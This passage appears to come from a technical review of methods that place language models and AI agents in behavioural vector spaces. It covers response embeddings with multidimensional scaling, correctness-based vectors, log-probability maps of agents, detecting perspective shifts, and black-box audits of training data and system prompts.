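Shifted test splits can reveal a problem if the researcher thinks to shift the right feature, but they don't change what the embedding learns. If accuracy drops, the embedding may have used a shortcut, or the agents may behave too similarly in the new region for anyone to tell them apart. To find out which, a researcher can fit and test a second probe entirely within the new region. If that probe succeeds, the embeddings separate the agents there but represent each agent differently in the two regions.

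It would also help to train one classifier on the states alone and another on the actions alone. If either identifies the agents as well as the embedding does, the split has not ruled out a shortcut. For Lichess, the state classifier would show whether the held-out positions still reveal who is playing.

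## Placing language models in a behavioural space

Recording every agent in the same contexts is difficult with people and robots but easy with language models, because a researcher can ask each model the same questions. The answers are often the only evidence available, since many companies let outsiders use a model without revealing its weights or training data. Researchers have developed several ways to turn these answers into a short vector for each model.

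### From answers to coordinates

Hayden Helm and colleagues introduced one method in a 2024 paper, *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models*. In a follow-up, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe these steps:

1. Each of n models answers the same m questions, r times each.
2. A text embedder, a separate network that gives similar texts similar vectors, turns every answer into a vector.
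3. The researcher averages each model's r vectors for each question. The average for model i and question q is x(i, q).
4. The distance between models i and j is D(i, j) = (1/m) √(Σ ‖x(i, q) − x(j, q)‖²), where the sum runs over the questions.
5. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) gives each model a few coordinates, chosen so that the distances between the models match D as closely as possible.

Unlike ToMnet, this method trains no network on the agents' behaviour. It relies on an existing text embedder to decide which answers are similar.

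*Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) divides by √m instead of m in step 4. If two models differ by the same amount on every question, dividing by √m keeps their distance constant as the researcher adds questions, whereas dividing by m shrinks it towards zero. For a fixed set of questions, the choice changes only the scale of the map.

To see how MDS works, suppose A and B are versions of the same model and C is unrelated. Their distances, in arbitrary units, are:

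| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| C | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The classical form of MDS converts each distance into

b(i, j) = −½ [D(i, j)² − R(i) − R(j) + G]

where R(i) is the average squared distance in row i and G is the average over the whole table. For A and B, this is −½ (100 − 89.7 − 89.7 + 97.3), or −9. The full result is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
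| A | 41 | −9 | −32 |
| B | −9 | 41 | −32 |
| C | −32 | −32 | 64 |

Each entry is the dot product of two models' positions, measured from the centre of the map. The eigenvectors of this table give the axes, and the eigenvalues (96 and 50) measure the spread along each axis. The coordinates are (−4, −5) for A, (−4, 5) for B and (8, 0) for C, which reproduce all three distances exactly. The first axis accounts for about two thirds of the spread, but a map with only that axis would put A and B at the same point.

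Adding a fourth model could move the centre and rotate the axes, so a model's coordinates are meaningful only relative to the other models on the map. Averaging a model's answers to a question also discards information. A model that alternates between two opposite answers has the same average as one whose answers always lie halfway between them. This problem didn't arise in Helm and colleagues' experiments because each model answered each question once.

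### Training data, safety and family

To test whether the coordinates reveal training data, Helm and colleagues trained 50 versions of Meta's Llama 2, each on 500 questions and answers from a public website. For half of the versions, the training data included some material on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. For the other half, it included none. When the models were mapped by their answers to ten political questions, the two groups separated. A model's position along the direction separating the groups had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the amount of political material in its training data. With ten questions on topics that none of the models had trained on, the correlation was 0.08, which is not statistically significant. It took about 50 such questions to classify the models as well as with ten political ones.

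Another test used 58 models related through further training or merging of weights. The researchers predicted how toxic a model's answers would be from the score of its nearest neighbour on the map. Given enough questions, the nearest neighbour's score predicted toxicity better than the average score of the model's known relatives, so the map contained information missing from the family tree.

Vectors can also help to show which models were derived from others. *LLM DNA* (2025) computes vectors for 305 models without additional training and reports that they reveal both documented and undocumented relationships. The undocumented ones are harder to confirm, because models may also resemble each other if their developers used similar training data.

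### Vectors from right and wrong answers

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, ignore the wording of answers and record only whether they are correct. Their data cover 112 open models and 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks. Training gives each model a vector v and learns to convert the text of each question into a vector u of the same length. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

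σ(w · (v ⊙ u) + b)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. If one dimension represented mathematical skill, for example, u would determine how much that skill mattered for a particular question.

The method was 74.1 per cent accurate at predicting whether a model would answer a new question correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for a nearest-neighbour method, which uses the model's results on similar questions. The comparison has no baseline that uses only each model's overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much the vectors show beyond which models are generally strong.

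Zhuang and colleagues also left out one benchmark at a time, learned vectors from the other nine, and fitted a linear regression to predict scores on the missing one. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the models into training and test sets. For seven benchmarks, predicted and actual scores had a significant rank correlation in at least 93 of the 100 splits. For the other three, the correlation was significant in between 3 and 10 splits, and about 5 would be expected by chance. One of these three was GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers suggest that skill on easier questions does not carry over to it.

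Adding a new model requires retraining, and the regression does not guarantee the accuracy of its predictions. Later methods address both problems. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) compares a new model's answers with stored answers from earlier models, which reduces the cost of a benchmark by up to a factor of ten. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses past results to choose the most informative questions for the new model, and calculates a confidence interval for its accuracy.

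Vectors based on correctness are largely unaffected by writing style, but they miss much of a model's behaviour. If one model refuses to answer a question and another invents an answer, both count as wrong. Questions without a correct answer, such as requests for advice, cannot be used.

### Agents that act

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many actions in a row, and two agents may succeed equally often by different routes. Fujikawa and colleagues place 100 open models on a map without running them in the environment. They start with 500 recorded episodes of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, which contain 10,388 actions by two of the models. Every model reads the same history before each action, and the researchers record the log-probability ℓ it gives to the action that followed. With M actions in total, the coordinates of model i are

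z(i, t) = [ℓ(i, t) − ℓ̄(i)] / √M

where ℓ̄(i) is the model's average over all M actions. Subtracting it removes the model's general level of confidence and leaves the pattern of actions it finds more or less natural. The approach extends *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), which used ordinary texts.

The researchers then predicted each model's success rate from the results of the other 99. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates. TextWorld is another text game, BFCL tests the use of software tools, and MiniWoB++ consists of small tasks on web pages.

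| Environment | Prediction from model size | Nearest neighbours on the map | Regression on the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The map works best in the game it came from, and on web tasks it does worse than simply knowing the model's size.

Neighbours on the map also act alike. In ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the remaining models. The difference was 0.65 for the five models with the most similar success rates and 0.40 for the five closest in size. Adjusting for success and size reduced the difference for map neighbours to 0.61, and requiring the neighbours to come from other model families reduced it further to 0.31. About half of the similarity that remained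 after the adjustment therefore seems to reflect family. In the other three environments, little similarity remained after adjusting for success and size.

For eight models, Fujikawa and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between trajectories directly, by running each model and having the others score its actions. The map ranked the pairs of models almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95) but typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5. It can therefore show which models are most alike, but not how different they are. The method also excludes models whose providers do not reveal the probabilities the models assign to given texts, and the behavioural comparisons use one attempt at each task.

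### Following models as they change

The same approach can track models over time. *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models* (2024) describes simulated systems in which models form groups, or silos. In some systems silo membership stayed the same, while in others models kept moving between silos. Some systems had not yet settled, with one silo growing while the others stopped attracting members. When each model could communicate with only a few others, the whole system did not seem to reach agreement.

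Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, added a statistical test for change. They simulated 99 members of the US Congress with a single language model. For each question, the model received the politician's name and their two most relevant tweets up to a given date. They asked 100 questions each about public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate, at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. Each agent answered every question 25 times.

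For each set of questions, they put all the dates on one map so that an agent's positions at different dates could be compared. To judge whether a movement was larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the agent's answers between the two dates and measured the resulting movement. On public health, the largest movements clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between a movement's size and its closeness in time to that period. The correlation was 0.34 for general politics, which is not significant, and 0.01 for sweets.

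The questions about sweets are a useful control, because a general change in how politicians write should have affected those answers too. But they can't rule out a change in style specific to tweets about health. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that their method does not yet distinguish harmless changes in style from consequential ones. The test also gave false positives in 5 to 10 per cent of simulated cases where no change had occurred. The agents did not talk to each other, so any interaction reached them only through the real politicians' tweets.

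### How the questions shape the map

Two models can be far apart on one set of questions and indistinguishable on another. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, express this by splitting the squared distance between models i and j on question q into

d²(q) = Σ α(q, k) φ(i, j, k)

The sum runs over the ways k in which models can differ. φ is how much the two models differ in way k, and α is how strongly the question brings out that difference. If α is zero for a share ρ of questions, m questions chosen at random all miss the difference with probability ρᵐ. In one of their experiments the estimate of ρ was 0.69, so five questions would all miss the difference 16 per cent of the time, and ten would 2 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because α is rarely exactly zero for real questions.

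The researchers tested the idea in three audits, which aimed to identify models trained on political material, models with a system prompt (hidden instructions from the operator) that favoured natural remedies and traditional methods, and company chatbots with access to confidential documents. The table shows how often a classifier was right when it used relevant questions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

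| Audit | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political training data | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Biased system prompt | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Confidential documents | 83% | 99% | 100% |

An auditor may not know which questions are relevant. Helm, Ohata and Priebe therefore estimated α from the differences between models' answers and selected the questions with high values. In all three audits, these questions worked better than random ones but not as well as those the researchers had designed to be relevant. The procedure selects the questions on which models differ most, whatever the reason, so it could miss a subtle property if the models also differ in a more obvious way.

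The choice of text embedder can also affect the results. In the system prompt audit, estimates made with the main embedder separated relevant from irrelevant questions, but those made with a smaller one did no better than chance. Bridgeford and Helm, however, found almost the same pattern of change with four different embedders.

### Writing style and answer length

Classifiers also did better than chance with irrelevant questions in all three audits, which suggests that the vectors contain more than the models' knowledge or opinions. In their earlier study, Helm and colleagues explain that texts on different topics use different words, so training on politics can affect a model's answers even to unrelated questions. A classifier might then detect political training data from a change in style, which is enough for an audit but does not show that the model has acquired political views.

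Helm, Ohata and Priebe tried to control for length by matching each political question with an unrelated one that was at least as long. This makes the two sets of questions more comparable, but one group of models could still give longer answers than the other. A more direct test would be to shorten all the answers to the same length, or rewrite them in a single style, and check whether the groups still separate.

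*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), which identifies models from their answers, subtracts the average answer vector for each question. This helps a classifier that compares answers to different questions, because it removes the topic. It wouldn't change Helm and colleagues' map, because subtracting the same vector from two models' answers doesn't change the distance between them. The subtraction also doesn't remove differences in style or length between models.

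*One Token Is Enough* (2026) leaves little room for style by requiring one-word answers. It repeatedly asks a model for, say, a random number from 1 to 100, in several languages, and uses the answer frequencies as a fingerprint. But a preference for certain numbers reveals very little about how a model will behave when asked for advice. As in poker and chess, features that identify an agent need not be important to its decisions.

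### The model or its instructions

In the system prompt audit, all 100 "models" were the same network with different instructions. The method therefore places a whole system on the map, including its instructions and any documents it can consult. This is useful for auditing a product, but comparing the underlying networks requires keeping everything else the same. The audit did not fully isolate the effect of the biased sentence, because the researchers generated the rest of the instructions separately for the two groups, and other differences in wording may have helped the classifier.

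Giving a model a single sentence can change its position in the space. Helm and colleagues made 550 versions of one network by giving each a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher. Half the sentences were about his scientific achievements and half about his support for eugenics. The first coordinate separated the two groups, and a version's neighbours in the space helped to predict how often it would say that Fisher was great. Outsiders often cannot see such instructions, and *Every Model Leaves a Trace* warns that differences between commercial services may come partly from the software that delivers the answers.

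An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that manages the model's memory, planning and actions. Fujikawa and colleagues kept the harness fixed for their map of 100 models, then combined 12 models with 12 harnesses in a separate experiment. Adding a component to the harness, such as written reasoning before each action, moved a model to a new position. In customer service tasks, adding two components together moved a model in nearly the same direction as the sum of their separate movements (a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction). In ALFWorld, the cosine was only 0.63.

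A harness can also change which differences between models are visible. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found in logs of programming agents that, with one simple harness, weak models stopped early while strong models explored for more than 40 turns. The paper therefore calculates a profile for each combination of model and harness.

Agents are harder to compare using public logs because different agents often worked on different tasks. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compares the actions of three agents, but one was solving mathematical word problems while the other two were fixing software, so its distinctive profile may reflect the task rather than the agent. The difference between the two software agents is more informative. The most common action was reasoning for one and executing commands for the other. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) starts with 345,667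 logs and groups them by model, task and harness. After removing poor records and sampling from the groups, it keeps 27,803 logs from 80 models and 50 harnesses. This grouping lets researchers compare agents on the same task when the logs include more than one agent working on it.

Logs can also contain the answer that an embedding is supposed to predict. *Divergent Paths* (2026) learns vectors from agents' actions and observations to predict whether an attempt will succeed. In a set of medical cases, the benchmark grades the diagnosis that the agent states in its last step, so the researchers removed that step before grouping the records.
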